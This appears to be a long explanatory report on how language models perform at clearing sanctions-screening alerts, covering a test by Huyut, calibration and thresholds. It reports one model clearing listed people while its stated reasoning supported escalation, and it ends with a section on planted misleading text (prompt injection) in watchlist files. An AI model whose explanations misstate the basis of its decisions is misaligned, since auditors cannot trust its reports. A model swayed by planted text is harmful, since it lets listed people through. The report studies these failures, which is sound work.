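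Disagreement can still be useful for deciding which cases to check first. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another, which gives a graded score even when both would choose the same answer. It recommends using the score to trigger abstention where a confident error is worse than no answer. The gains can be small. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), models abstained on the 20% of a set of ambiguous questions they were least certain about. When uncertainty was measured by combining disagreement between models with each model's own inconsistency, 60.2% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 59.5% for the better of the two signals alone.

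Estimating the probability that an agreed decision is correct requires checking a sample of agreed decisions against better evidence. OpenSanctions has not reported how often its models disagree, or how often they are wrong when they agree. If about 2% of the agreed merges were wrong, a random sample of roughly 750 would measure the rate to within one percentage point. Merges and non-matches should be sampled separately, and so should pairs with full records and pairs with little more than a name, because a single average could hide a group in which the models are usually wrong together.

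## A pre-registered test of clearing bank alerts

OpenSanctions' default prompt told models to answer "match" unless they had proof of a difference. Almost the same instruction is much safer at a bank if cases without that proof go to an investigator. Huyut tested such an instruction in November 2026 on the level-1 analyst's job of clearing or escalating alerts. Before any model saw the study's data, he wrote down his hypotheses, measures and statistical tests, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the files that would reveal later changes.

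The earlier experiment Huyut considers closest to his is in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its model screened TikTok Pay customers against risk lists and learned from human experts as the rules changed, but the data were private and there was no fixed written policy. Huyut used public lists, invented customers and one policy, so other people can repeat his test.

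### The customers

The watchlist had 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Each entry had at least one date of birth and one name in Latin letters. Many people appear on both lists, so Huyut linked their entries and counted 5,296 different people.

He then invented 12,200 customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people whose names were written in one of six ways, from an exact copy to a Turkish respelling. Half of the 1,200 had a date of birth that fully agreed with the list. The other half had a small error of the kind clerks make: the day and month swapped, the year off by one, or one digit of the day changed.

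The other 11,000 customers were innocent. Some were namesakes of listed people, born at least five years before or after any listed date. Others, the near-name customers, shared a listed person's date of birth but had a different, similar-looking family name. The rest had random dates of birth and either common Turkish names or recombined names from the lists.

### What the search lost

A conventional search compared the names and raised an alert for each list entry that scored at least 85 out of 100, up to five per customer. A second search used embeddings, which represent each name as a list of numbers so that similar names lie close together, even in different scripts. The first search raised 5,823 alerts, and the two together raised 7,383.

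| Listed person's name on the bank's record | Found by the first search | Found by both searches together |
|---|---|---|
| Exact primary name | 100% | 100% |
| Known alias | 100% | 100% |
| Word order changed or a part dropped | 100% | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% | 99.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% | 96% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% | 74% |

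The first search missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, more than three times as many as any of the models later cleared. The models could not escalate these people because the search produced no alerts for them. The embeddings recovered 22 of the 83 but added 1,560 alerts, or about 71 for each person found. They helped more with Cyrillic names, whose list entries often include the original script.

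Banks have to fix such misses in the search itself. According to OFSI, Bank of Scotland's software raised no alert in 2023 because it did not treat the changed letters as equivalent and the list had too few alternative spellings. OFSI thought that fixing either problem might have been enough. A bank with Turkish customers can likewise set up its software to handle Turkish spelling conventions or add the Turkish spellings to its list.

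When the FCA tested firms' systems, it found some more mundane causes. Honorifics could lower a name's score below the alert threshold, some systems left out one-word names by default, and long names could exceed a character limit and fail without raising an alert.

### Escalation as the written default

Huyut gave the models a 291-word bank policy. It allows an analyst to clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person. The date of birth must be incompatible with every date on the entry, or the name must differ from every listed name and alias. Small date discrepancies do not count as conflicts, and respellings, changes of word order and dropped middle names do not make a name different. A different nationality is not enough to clear an alert. The analyst must escalate every other alert.

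Under this policy, a model has to recognise only that it has no clear evidence against a match, not that a case like Mr Haddad's is doubtful. But the policy doesn't define "clear" numerically, so each model in effect applies its own standard, and the bank has no threshold to adjust.

The models received one alert at a time, with the policy, the customer's name, date of birth and nationality, and the full list entry. They had to classify the name as the same, a variant or different, and the date of birth as a match, a minor discrepancy or a conflict. They then gave a decision and a reason.

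A reply that the software could not read counted as an escalation. This is safe, but an investigator learns nothing about the customer from an escalation caused by a formatting error. In a pilot, one of the three models gave unreadable replies to 3.8% of alerts. Huyut dropped a fourth model, GLM-5.3, because only 59% of its replies were readable. Its hidden reasoning had used up the space allowed for the answer.

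Huyut excluded 72 innocent customers from the scoring as indeterminate. Each had at least one alert that met neither condition for clearing it, so escalation would have been correct under the policy. A careful analyst could clear every innocent customer who remained, so the results don't show how the models treat innocent people whose records leave real doubt.

### Less work, but more misses

Huyut compared the three models with fixed rules. One rule escalated only customers whose dates matched exactly, so it missed the listed people whose dates had a small discrepancy, about half of the total. A better rule applied the policy's date clause, clearing an alert if the dates conflicted and escalating it otherwise. The table gives the results for alerts from the first search.

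| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people cleared, of 1,117 with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 135.5 | 0 |
| Date rule | 24.4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 17 |

All three models escalated fewer innocent customers than the date rule, which escalated 298. Gemma escalated only 7. The models cleared between 1.5% and 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert, compared with 1.8% for the rule. On these figures, Gemma looks better than the rule on both measures.

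However, the saving depends heavily on the invented customers. All of the date rule's unnecessary escalations were near-name customers, and Huyut had given them the same date of birth as the listed person. Few strangers with similar names share a full date of birth, so at a real bank the date rule alone would clear most false alerts where both records give complete dates. A model's judgement of names would save more work where the list gives only a year, as it does for the arms dealer.

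The models had a clearer advantage on the alerts that only the embeddings raised. Among these alerts, the rule also cleared any with a conventional name score below 85. It therefore cleared about 20 of the 22 listed people whom the second search had recovered, while the models escalated nearly all of them. A bank gains little from widening its search if the next stage reapplies the old similarity test.

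### Twenty-one wrong birthdays

The date rule should not have cleared any listed people, because Huyut had not meant to give any of them a conflicting date. He traced its misses to a fault in the program that generated the customers. When changing one digit of the day produced a zero or a number above 28, the program wrote 18 instead. Someone born on the 30th could therefore appear in the bank's records as born on the 18th, a two-digit change that the policy treats as a conflict.

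The fault affected 21 of the 600 listed people who were meant to have small discrepancies. The search missed one of them. The date rule cleared the other 20, as the policy required, and each clearance counted as a miss. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19. The models therefore had fewer misses than the rule on these cases because they departed from the policy.

Leaving out the faulty records reversed the main safety result. Huyut had decided in advance that a model would pass if its miss rate for listed people exceeded the rule's by less than 2 percentage points across the whole 95% confidence interval. All three models passed the registered test, which included the faulty records. Without them, the rule missed nobody and the upper ends of the models' intervals rose to between 2.5 and 3.2 points, so no model passed.

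That does not prove that every model exceeds the margin. Gemma cleared 17 of the remaining 1,097 listed people, or about 1.5%, but the sample was too small to rule out a rate above 2%. Ruling that out at the same observed rate would have required roughly 2,900 listed people with alerts. Qwen's rate was 2.2%, which is over the margin.

The rule's perfect score is also weak evidence of how it would perform at real banks, because it follows from how Huyut built the data. Real listed people may use false papers, and banks may record their dates wrongly. By accident, the test included 20 listed customers with wrong birthdays, the only listed people in it with such dates, and the rule cleared all of them. Their dates were at most 13 days out, so the models may have treated the errors as small discrepancies. A bank could catch the same people with a more tolerant rule, such as one that escalates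 any date in the right month and year.

The fault was already visible in the pilot, where two faulty records gave the rule a miss rate of 1.8%, but Huyut did not investigate. He now recommends that, before the main run begins, researchers trace every miss by a rule that should make none.

Even without the fault, the bank's choice depends on how rare true matches are. At the earlier costs of £20 for a review and £100,000 for a missed match, Gemma would be cheaper than the date rule only if there were more than about 440 innocent customers with alerts for each listed customer. Many banks may have more than that, but they would also have fewer innocent customers who share a listed person's birthday, so Gemma would save less on each innocent customer.

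### Three ways to clear the wrong person

The models missed similar numbers of listed people for quite different reasons. The table leaves out the faulty records.

| Model | Listed people cleared | Called the dates a conflict | Called the names different | Cleared against its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

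DeepSeek was too strict about dates. All but one of the people it missed had a small date discrepancy, which it usually called a conflict despite an explicit instruction in the policy not to. Models in the OpenSanctions test made the same mistake under a prompt that stressed conflicts, but DeepSeek's errors suggest that even a clear instruction may not prevent this.

Gemma was too strict about names. It often treated a change of word order or a typing error as a different name, again contrary to the policy. This strictness may also help explain why it correctly cleared so many near-name customers. If so, making it accept more variants would reduce the saving.

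Qwen's errors are the most troubling. In 17 cases it cleared a listed person even though it had found neither a conflicting date nor a different name. It had usually described the name as a variant and the date as compatible, and the policy requires escalation in that case. An auditor who read only the explanation would have found a correct analysis and no sign that the decision was wrong.

Each model's decisions agreed with its own assessments in at least 98.6% of alerts, but the few contradictions account for most of Qwen's misses.

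*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports a similar "knowing-doing gap". In one experiment, a model had to calculate a score for each possible action and then choose the one with the highest score. Its written calculations identified the right action 89% of the time, but it did not always take that action. The task was very different from screening, so the result doesn't explain Qwen's errors, but it is another reason not to infer a model's decision from its reasoning.

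A correct decision can also come with a poor explanation. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models apply written rules to contracts, policies and similar material. In one example, a model rightly rejects a claim but cites a missed deadline, which a waiver had excused, instead of the lack of coverage. Between 24.8% and 76.7% of the models' correct answers had incomplete grounds. The standard is strict, since an answer can fail for omitting a required condition even if its stated reasons are enough to reach the decision.

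Having another model read the explanations would not help much. Of the 18 automatic evaluators that Zhao and colleagues tested, the best scored 57% at telling complete grounds from incomplete ones, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen's contradictions are much easier to find because its assessments and decision are in separate fields that an ordinary program can compare.

### A division of labour that nobody has tested

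Huyut suggests dividing the work between a program, a model and a person, though he did not test the arrangement:

1. A fixed rule compares the dates.
2. The model judges only whether the names are different. It may clear an alert on the name alone only if it is confident and the name is not close to a transliteration of a listed one.
3. A program checks that each decision follows from the stated assessments, and catches any that do not.
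4. People review a sample of the cleared alerts, especially those that a model cleared because of the name.

The published errors allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If the date rule had prevented every miss for which a model's stated reason was dates, and the consistency check had caught all of Qwen's contradictions, DeepSeek would have missed 3 of the 1,097 listed people, Qwen 1, and Gemma 11. This is a best case, because the repairs target errors already found in the same data and the models' decisions about names might change without a question about dates.

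The consistency check would probably add few escalations. Qwen gave contradictory answers on at most about 100 alerts, so even if every one of these became an extra escalation, Qwen with the check would have sent fewer than 200 innocent customers to an investigator, compared with 298 under the date rule.

Gemma's errors on 11 names are harder to fix. Requiring a model to be confident could help, but the models in this test gave no measure of confidence. It is therefore unknown whether Gemma's confidence was lower for those 11 people than for the roughly 290 near-name customers it cleared correctly.

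Reviewers could look for such errors among the cleared alerts. A bank that reviews only escalations will find the unnecessary ones but never a listed person whom the model cleared. In this test, a reviewer who checked all of Gemma's clearances without a date conflict would have read about 300 cases and found the 11 listed people, roughly one in 27. But the date rule would have escalated these same cases, so checking them all would bring back the work that the model had saved.

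Checking only a sample of clearances keeps most of the saving but finds fewer errors. If one in every thousand customers with alerts is a listed person, a model with Gemma's miss rate would clear about one listed person per 65,000 such customers. A random sample of a few hundred clearances would almost certainly contain none. A bank could instead add invented listed customers to the queue, generated much as Huyut generated his, and count how many the model clears. The FCA lists periodic testing of alert investigations as good practice, and it found that poor handling of alerts had led firms to dismiss true matches.

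A more cautious bank could let only people clear alerts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes an example AI agent that investigates money-laundering alerts and recommends what to do, while an analyst must approve every outcome. The profile expressly excludes sanctions evasion, so it is not an endorsement of such an agent for sanctions work. A similar arrangement for sanctions alerts would fit more easily with the EU's coming rule on human intervention, but it would save only part of the analyst's time. The analyst would also have to check each recommendation against its reasons, or errors like Qwen's could still get through.

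Real customers may also be harder to judge than invented ones. Rules generated the name variants and typing errors, and every list entry had a date of birth, so none had only a name. But many banks also compare places of birth and identity numbers, which could help settle some doubtful cases.

Better models might make fewer of these mistakes. Huyut chose open models because Turkish law requires banks to keep their main systems in the country and restricts sending personal data abroad. He used three models of moderate size, with reasoning switched off. Reasoning might have prevented some of Qwen's contradictions, but it would have taken longer. Even without it, the median reply took between 1.4 and 9.4 seconds, depending on the model.

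## Getting a usable probability from a language model

Huyut would let a model clear an alert on the name alone only if the model was confident, but his models gave no confidence score. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Entity, Different Script* that a model can have a fairly good internal score even when its answers are almost useless.

Gopal and colleagues took 601 people from Wikidata who each had a usual name and another one, such as a birth name or a pseudonym. Both names were available in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. The researchers asked models in Marathi whether the two names belonged to the same person. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accepted 35.1% of the true matches when both names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari. It rejected more than 99% of the non-matches in either script.

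Before a model answers, it gives every possible next word or letter a score. Gopal and colleagues subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes", so a result above zero meant "yes". They averaged this margin over six versions of the question. They then used the Devanagari names of 120 people to choose one constant to add to every margin, and tested that constant on 120 other people.

| Devanagari names, Marathi questions | Original margin | Margin plus a constant |
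|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted, of 120 | 7 | 97 |
| Non-matches accepted, of 120 | 1 | 6 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.525 | 0.879 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true matches accepted and the share of non-matches rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding a constant shifts every pair's score equally and cannot change their order, so the whole improvement came from moving the threshold. The model already scored most true matches above most non-matches, but nearly all the scores were below zero.

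At these rates, in a queue of 10,000 alerts with 100 true matches, the corrected model would find about 81 of the matches instead of 6, but needless reviews would rise from about 80 to about 500. Real alerts would probably cause more needless reviews, because a bank's search raises alerts for similar names. The non-matches in the test paired people with similar careers whose names look nothing alike, such as Lady Gaga and Reese Witherspoon. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the names reached a balanced accuracy of 0.933, better than the corrected model. The program's balanced accuracy fell to 0.796 when Gopal and colleagues chose non-matches with more similar names.

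### One threshold for every script

The right threshold depends on the script in which a name is written. If a bank used Qwen with one threshold for everyone, it would miss listed people far more often when it held their names in Devanagari. In a second test, on 374 of the same people, the model accepted 48.8% of the true matches in Latin letters and 5.3% in Malayalam script.

Other models make the opposite error and wrongly flag innocent customers. Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, accepted most pairs, whether or not they matched. Asked in English, it wrongly accepted 78% of the non-matches in Devanagari and 59% of those in Latin letters. Changing a shared threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, a threshold low enough for Qwen to find listed people in Devanagari would wrongly flag more customers whose names are in Latin letters.

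Separate thresholds remove only part of this unfairness, though a large part, because the scores also separate matches from non-matches less well in non-Latin scripts. Gopal and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true match scores above a randomly chosen non-match. In the first test, AUROC was 3.7 percentage points lower for Devanagari than for Latin script. In the second, it was 92.5% for Malayalam and 99.0% for Latin. With scores like these, a bank can give both groups the same rate of missed matches or the same rate of false matches, but probably not both.

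It would also need many thresholds. Asking in English instead of Marathi raised Qwen's acceptance of true matches in Devanagari from 8.5% to 28.2%. When the two names were in different scripts, acceptance depended on which came first. Using software to convert the names to Latin letters did not reliably improve results, because it produced the familiar Latin spelling for fewer than one name in twenty.

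Gopal and colleagues tested only five fairly small models, so the newest ones may do better. Even among the five tested, the gap with Marathi questions was 25.8 points for Mistral-Small but 6.9 for Sarvam-M, a model of the same size adapted to Indian languages.

### Where a score can come from

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model for a number. Huang and colleagues did this with merchant names and used the result only for ranking, because a stated 0.70 does not mean a 70% chance of being right. When both of their models chose the same merchant with at least 0.70 confidence, the choice was correct 98.9% of the time, rising to 99.8% at a threshold of 0.95. A bank can use such scores if it measures how often answers at each score are correct on its own cases, although stated scores often cluster at the ends of the scale.

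Low confidence in a match also does not imply high confidence in a non-match. In the merchant test, a choice below the threshold counted as "no match". When Huang and colleagues raised that threshold from 0.80 to 0.86, the two models agreed on "no match" for 64 more records, 40 of which had a match. The models had tentatively picked a merchant, but the stricter threshold converted those uncertain choices to "no match". A bank would make the same mistake if it cleared every alert scored below "confident match", so it needs a separate, lower threshold for clearing.

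The probabilities a model assigns to tokens (words or parts of words) provide a score without asking the model to state a number. If m is the margin between "yes" and "no", then 1/(1 + e^−m) is the probability of "yes" when those are the only two choices, so a margin of 3 gives about 95%. This scale is much finer than whole numbers from 0 to 100, but not every model supplier provides token probabilities. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the last token mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already reached, and that token's probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. The scores can also change between runs. Gopal and colleagues found that processing the same questions in different groups moved margins near the threshold by up to 1.5 and changed 0.4% of the answers. A bank that has to justify a decision months later should therefore store the score.

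Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. It works with any model, but it is too coarse for clearing alerts. If a model answers "non-match" 50 times out of 50, its underlying rate of answering "match" could still be nearly 6%. With the costs given earlier, the bank should clear only alerts with a match probability below 0.02%, and showing that the rate is that low would take about 15,000 answers with no "match" among them. Even then, the answers could be consistent but wrong, as in Ding's tests.

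A model can also compare candidates instead of scoring each pair alone. Huang and colleagues showed their models 19 to 21 possible merchants at once and let them choose one or none. For a watchlist, a model could be given the three customers who share a listed man's name and choose the best fit. This uses evidence that separate scores ignore, such as only one of the three having been born in the right town. The options must include "no match", as with Lam and colleagues' probabilities, because the listed man may be none of the three. Comparing alerts two at a time would rank them for reviewers but wouldn't show how many are true matches.

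In five comparisons by Huang and colleagues, higher reasoning settings took 1.8 to 5 times as long and made no measurable difference to overall quality.

### Expected calibration error

Whatever its source, a score needs checking against known answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the pairs into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the actual match rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, counting each bin in proportion to its size:

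ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |match rate in bin b − average score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of pairs in the bin and N is the total. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 alerts.

| Alerts | Average score | True matches | Match rate | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1% | 18 | 2% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 40% | 12 | 20% | 20 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 95% | 28 | 70% | 25 | 1.0 |

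Three in ten of the alerts scored around 95% are wrong, and the lowest bin holds 18 listed people when the scores imply nine, even though the ECE is only 3.1 percentage points. Those nine extra people are the most serious error in the table for a bank that clears low-scoring alerts, but they add less than a percentage point to the ECE.

The study of RoBERTa by Kamsteeg and colleagues shows the same problem in real data. On citations, the average gap was only 0.4 points, but the worst bin was off by 70 to 78 points. Such large gaps occurred at scores the model seldom gave, generally in the middle, where a bank would put its review zone. Kamsteeg and colleagues suggest choosing the measure to suit the purpose, since other measures use the worst gap or give large gaps extra weight.

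### Correcting the scores

If the scores rank pairs well, a formula fitted to labelled cases can turn them into better probabilities. The simplest formula, which Gopal and colleagues used, adds a constant to each score. This corrects a model that is biased toward "no" or toward "yes".

Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme by dividing the logarithm of the odds by a number T, the temperature. With T = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones, so a score of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 91%, and a score of 1% becomes about 9%. A score of 0.01%, which is low enough to clear an alert at the earlier costs, becomes about 1%, which is fifty times too high to clear it.

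Kamsteeg and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of pairs, then applied it to another. The ECE fell from 1.9 to 1.5 points on products and from 5.5 to 4.2 on companies. The best temperatures were usually above 1, which confirms that the original scores were too extreme. But on products, a measure that gives more weight to large gaps rose from 5.6 to 6.3 points, so some of the large gaps grew even though the average gap shrank. Two other methods, which averaged several slightly different versions of the model, helped less consistently. Kamsteeg and colleagues think the versions were too similar because they shared most of their network.

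Temperature scaling would not have helped with Qwen's scores, because most true matches scored below 50% and the method pulls every score towards 50% but never across it. A bank can instead fit a constant and a temperature together, which takes only a little more data.

The RoBERTa results are encouraging for a bank that can train its own matcher, but they don't carry over easily to a chat model. Kamsteeg and colleagues trained RoBERTa on labelled pairs from the collections they tested it on, including 67,596 pairs of companies, and added a layer solely to output a match probability. Between 11% and 28% of the test pairs were matches. None of the records described people. The study shows that a simple correction can work when labelled pairs are plentiful and the new cases resemble the old ones. It doesn't cover the number a chat model gives when asked how sure it is.

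Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of a match never falls as the score rises. Suppose a bank sorts 1,000 labelled alerts from lowest to highest score, splits them into five groups of 200 and finds match rates of 0%, 1%, 4%, 2% and 30%. The fourth group's rate is lower than the third's, so the method merges the two groups and gives both 3%. In practice it starts from single alerts and merges neighbours until the rates no longer fall. It can correct a misplaced threshold, extreme scores or a more irregular fault, but it needs more data than a formula with one or two fitted numbers. It also gives the lowest group a probability of 0% because that group contains no matches, although 200 alerts without a match are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, which is 75 times the threshold for clearing.

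### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set thresholds directly, without estimating a probability. Suppose a bank has the scores of 99 past alerts that proved to be true matches. If the next true match comes from the same source, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the lowest score of the 100. A bank that clears only alerts scoring below all 99 will therefore clear at most 1% of true matches on average. This holds however badly calibrated the model is, but a poor model makes the threshold so low that the bank can clear very few alerts.

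With n known matches and a limit of α on the share cleared, the threshold is the kth-lowest score among those matches, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. If Huyut's models had given scores, the threshold for a 1% limit would have been the tenth-lowest score among his 1,097 correctly generated listed customers. A bank with only ten known matches cannot guarantee a limit below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

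The bank sets the upper threshold the same way, using known non-matches, which every bank has in large numbers. It accepts an alert as a match only if the alert scores above nearly all of them. Alerts between the two thresholds go to a human reviewer. Like Fellegi and Sunter's rule, this gives the bank two error limits and a review zone. It does so without estimates of m and u, but does not guarantee the smallest possible number of reviews.

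The guarantee depends on new cases being like the old ones. A threshold set on Latin names would fail on Devanagari names with Qwen, so each script needs its own known matches, at least 99 of them for a 1% limit. A new version of the model also needs a new threshold. Past matches are also biased because they include only the listed people the bank caught, and those it missed probably had lower scores. The bank can add invented customers to represent the missed ones, but then the guarantee covers only customers invented in the same way.

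The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of known matches. With 99 known matches, about one bank in seven would by chance get a threshold that clears more than 2% of true matches. Larger samples reduce this risk.

A bank also has to apply the error limit to true matches separately, because many conformal methods limit the error rate over all cases. In a queue where one alert in a hundred is a match, clearing every alert would miss every match and still meet an overall 1% limit.

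### When true matches become rare

The separate limits survive a change in the base rate, but probabilities do not. In the benchmark by Smith and colleagues, about 77% of the pairs are matches. Suppose a model's scores are perfectly calibrated there, and a bank uses them in a queue where one alert in 1,000 is a match. The correction multiplies the odds by the new prior odds and divides them by the old:

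new odds = score odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

The old prior odds are 77 to 23, or 3.35 to 1. The new ones are 1 to 999. The bank therefore has to divide the odds from each score by about 3,340.

| Score calibrated where 77% match | Probability where 1 in 1,000 match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 0.27% |
| 99% | 2.9% |
| 99.9% | 23% |
| 99.99% | 75% |

An analyst who relied on an uncorrected score of 99% would treat 97 unlisted people as listed for every three who are on the watchlist. In base-2 logarithms, the correction is again a constant, 11.7, which is subtracted from the total match weight.

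The correction saves reviews of alerts with low scores. With the earlier costs, the bank should clear alerts with a match probability below 0.02% and accept those above 99%. These thresholds correspond to original scores of 40% and 99.9997%. Without the correction, the bank would send alerts scored at 10% or 20% to reviewers when it could have cleared them. It would also accept matches at scores that are far too low. A model that gives whole numbers from 0 to 100 cannot give a score at the upper threshold, since 99 is too low and 100 means certainty, which no prior odds can change.

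The formula assumes that matches look the same in both places, as do non-matches, and that only their proportions differ. That is doubtful here, because bank records often contain fewer details than watchlist records. The bank must also know roughly what its base rate is. If one alert in 10,000 were a match instead of one in 1,000, a score of 99.99% would mean a 23% chance of a match instead of 75%. The formula also requires scores that were calibrated at a known base rate. A chat model's stated 90% was not, so the bank has to calibrate it first on labelled alerts. If the prompt tells the model how rare matches are, applying the formula as well may adjust for that rarity twice.

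In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the people behind online accounts. In one test of 338 people, the model identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. In a smaller test of 33 scientists, it identified 9 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and refused or abstained on 22, though the researchers had to judge these answers by hand and could not fully verify them. A bank should record refusals to do the task separately from abstentions for lack of evidence.

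Every one of the 338 people could be found, so abstaining was never the ideal answer. On a watchlist it nearly always is, or rather the ideal answer is "nobody". Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when only a share π of the cases has a match:

precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f).

Here t and w are the shares of findable people for whom the model gives the right name and a wrong name, and f is the share of other people for whom it gives any name. In the larger test, t was 67% and w was 7.4%. The test can't be used to check f, but if f were also 7.4%, precision would fall from 90% when every case has a match to 8% when one in a hundred does.

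In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues included 5,000 cases with a match and 5,000 without. They calculated that even if only one case in 10,000 had a match, the model could find 9% of the matches with 90% precision. That would require the model to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the cases without a match. They must therefore have used a threshold at which it wrongly matched none of the 5,000. But none in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be about 1.5%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates vary widely when matches are this rare. A bank that tests a matcher on a few thousand innocent customers faces the same limit.

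### How often current models guess

A model that abstains in the right cases would need less correction afterwards, and current models differ greatly in how often they do so. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions in business, law, health and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is in effect a rate of guessing. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model does not answer correctly, which also include those it answers partially or not at all.

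In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The published scores allow a rough count of what happens to 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
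| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets about seven more questions right than Carbon, but also twelve more wrong. That tradeoff may be good for someone who can check the answers, but it is bad for a bank that clears alerts without review.

Newer models do not always guess less. GPT-6 Astra brought the rate down from 92% to 51% at its launch, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which used an older version of the test. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. A bank cannot assume that an update leaves abstention unchanged.

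These questions test what a model remembers, while judging an alert mostly requires weighing the details it is given. A model that guesses at trivia might still notice that a list entry has no date of birth. The rates matter more when a match depends on general knowledge, such as whether Schlins and Schruns are different villages or whether people who hold one office often go on to hold another.

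### Training a model to abstain

Whether a model guesses depends partly on how its developers score it in training. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c × (1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above c/(1 + c). If wrong answers lose no points, any chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining. With a penalty of 1 point, which Artificial Analysis uses in its overall score, guessing is better when p is above 50%. To make a model abstain below 99%, the penalty has to be 99 points. A watchlist model would need a much larger penalty for clearing a listed person than for flagging an innocent one.

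Training can also reward an accurate probability. One common penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. If the true probability is 45%, the average penalty is 0.25 for stating 45%, 0.45 for stating 0% and 0.55 for stating 100%, so the accurate figure has the lowest penalty. However, this penalty barely changes with the small differences in probability that matter most for clearing alerts. Stating 0.02% when the true probability is 0.1% adds less than a millionth to the average penalty, but by the costs given earlier, it leads the model to clear an alert that a person should have reviewed.

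Changing a model's internal calculations may achieve no more than moving its decision threshold. Gopal and colleagues used 361 people to find a fixed change to Qwen's internal calculations that made it accept more true matches. On new people, the change raised the share of true matches accepted in Devanagari from 6.5% to 33.5%, with 1.5% of non-matches wrongly accepted. Adding a constant to the final score instead, chosen to keep false matches similarly rare, raised the share to 31.2%, with 1.2% of non-matches wrongly accepted.

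Training examples are also a problem, because most datasets label pairs only as matches or non-matches. Huang and colleagues want to train smaller models on answers that two larger models agree on. At their chosen thresholds, only 5 of the 938 agreed matches were wrong, but the agreed "no match" answers include the 46 missed matches that no threshold could catch. "No match" can mean either that nothing fits or that the evidence was too weak to decide, so a smaller model trained on these labels could learn to answer "no match" when it should abstain.

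Huang and colleagues have not yet trained the smaller models. They could drop the agreed non-matches, which would leave labels that are 99.5% correct but no examples of a non-match. Having people check the non-matches would take more work but keep examples of both matches and non-matches. For watchlists, the pairs that OpenSanctions' analysts marked "undecided" would be useful examples of when to abstain, provided the model sees the same evidence that left the analysts in doubt.

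## Misleading text in the file

Calibration and thresholds help little if someone can change a model's answer by adding text to the file it reads. OpenSanctions now collects biographies from parliamentary and other official websites because its models need descriptive text to tell people apart. It expects that someone will eventually plant a sentence in one, such as a claim that a minister "has never been involved in any money laundering". It also doubts that models should read a bank's own notes. The private bank Coutts's papers on the politician Nigel Farage, made public in 2023, mixed financial facts with opinions such as "disingenuous grifter".

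OpenSanctions calls the minister's sentence a prompt injection, which is text in the data that a model takes as an instruction. As worded, the sentence is a claim, not an instruction. The claim may be false, and even if it is true, it is irrelevant to whether a bank's customer is that minister. Instructions, false evidence and irrelevant suggestions can all change a model's answer, but they need different defences.

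No public test has measured how misleading text in a file affects a model's decision on a watchlist alert. Huyut gave his models only structured fields. In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) had models read web pages about sanctioned people and others, but they compared average risk scores between groups and did not plant misleading text. To check identity, they asked the model how confident it was that a page described a person with a given name, so a page about a namesake could score highly. The best evidence on misleading text comes from other tasks, such as reading contracts and résumés.

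### What a match-weight rule ignores

A match-weight rule compares coded fields. A sentence in the notes has no m- or u-probability, so it cannot change the score. Anyone who wants to manipulate the score has to falsify a field. With the earlier values, replacing an agreeing date of birth with a conflicting one divides the odds of a match by 475,000.

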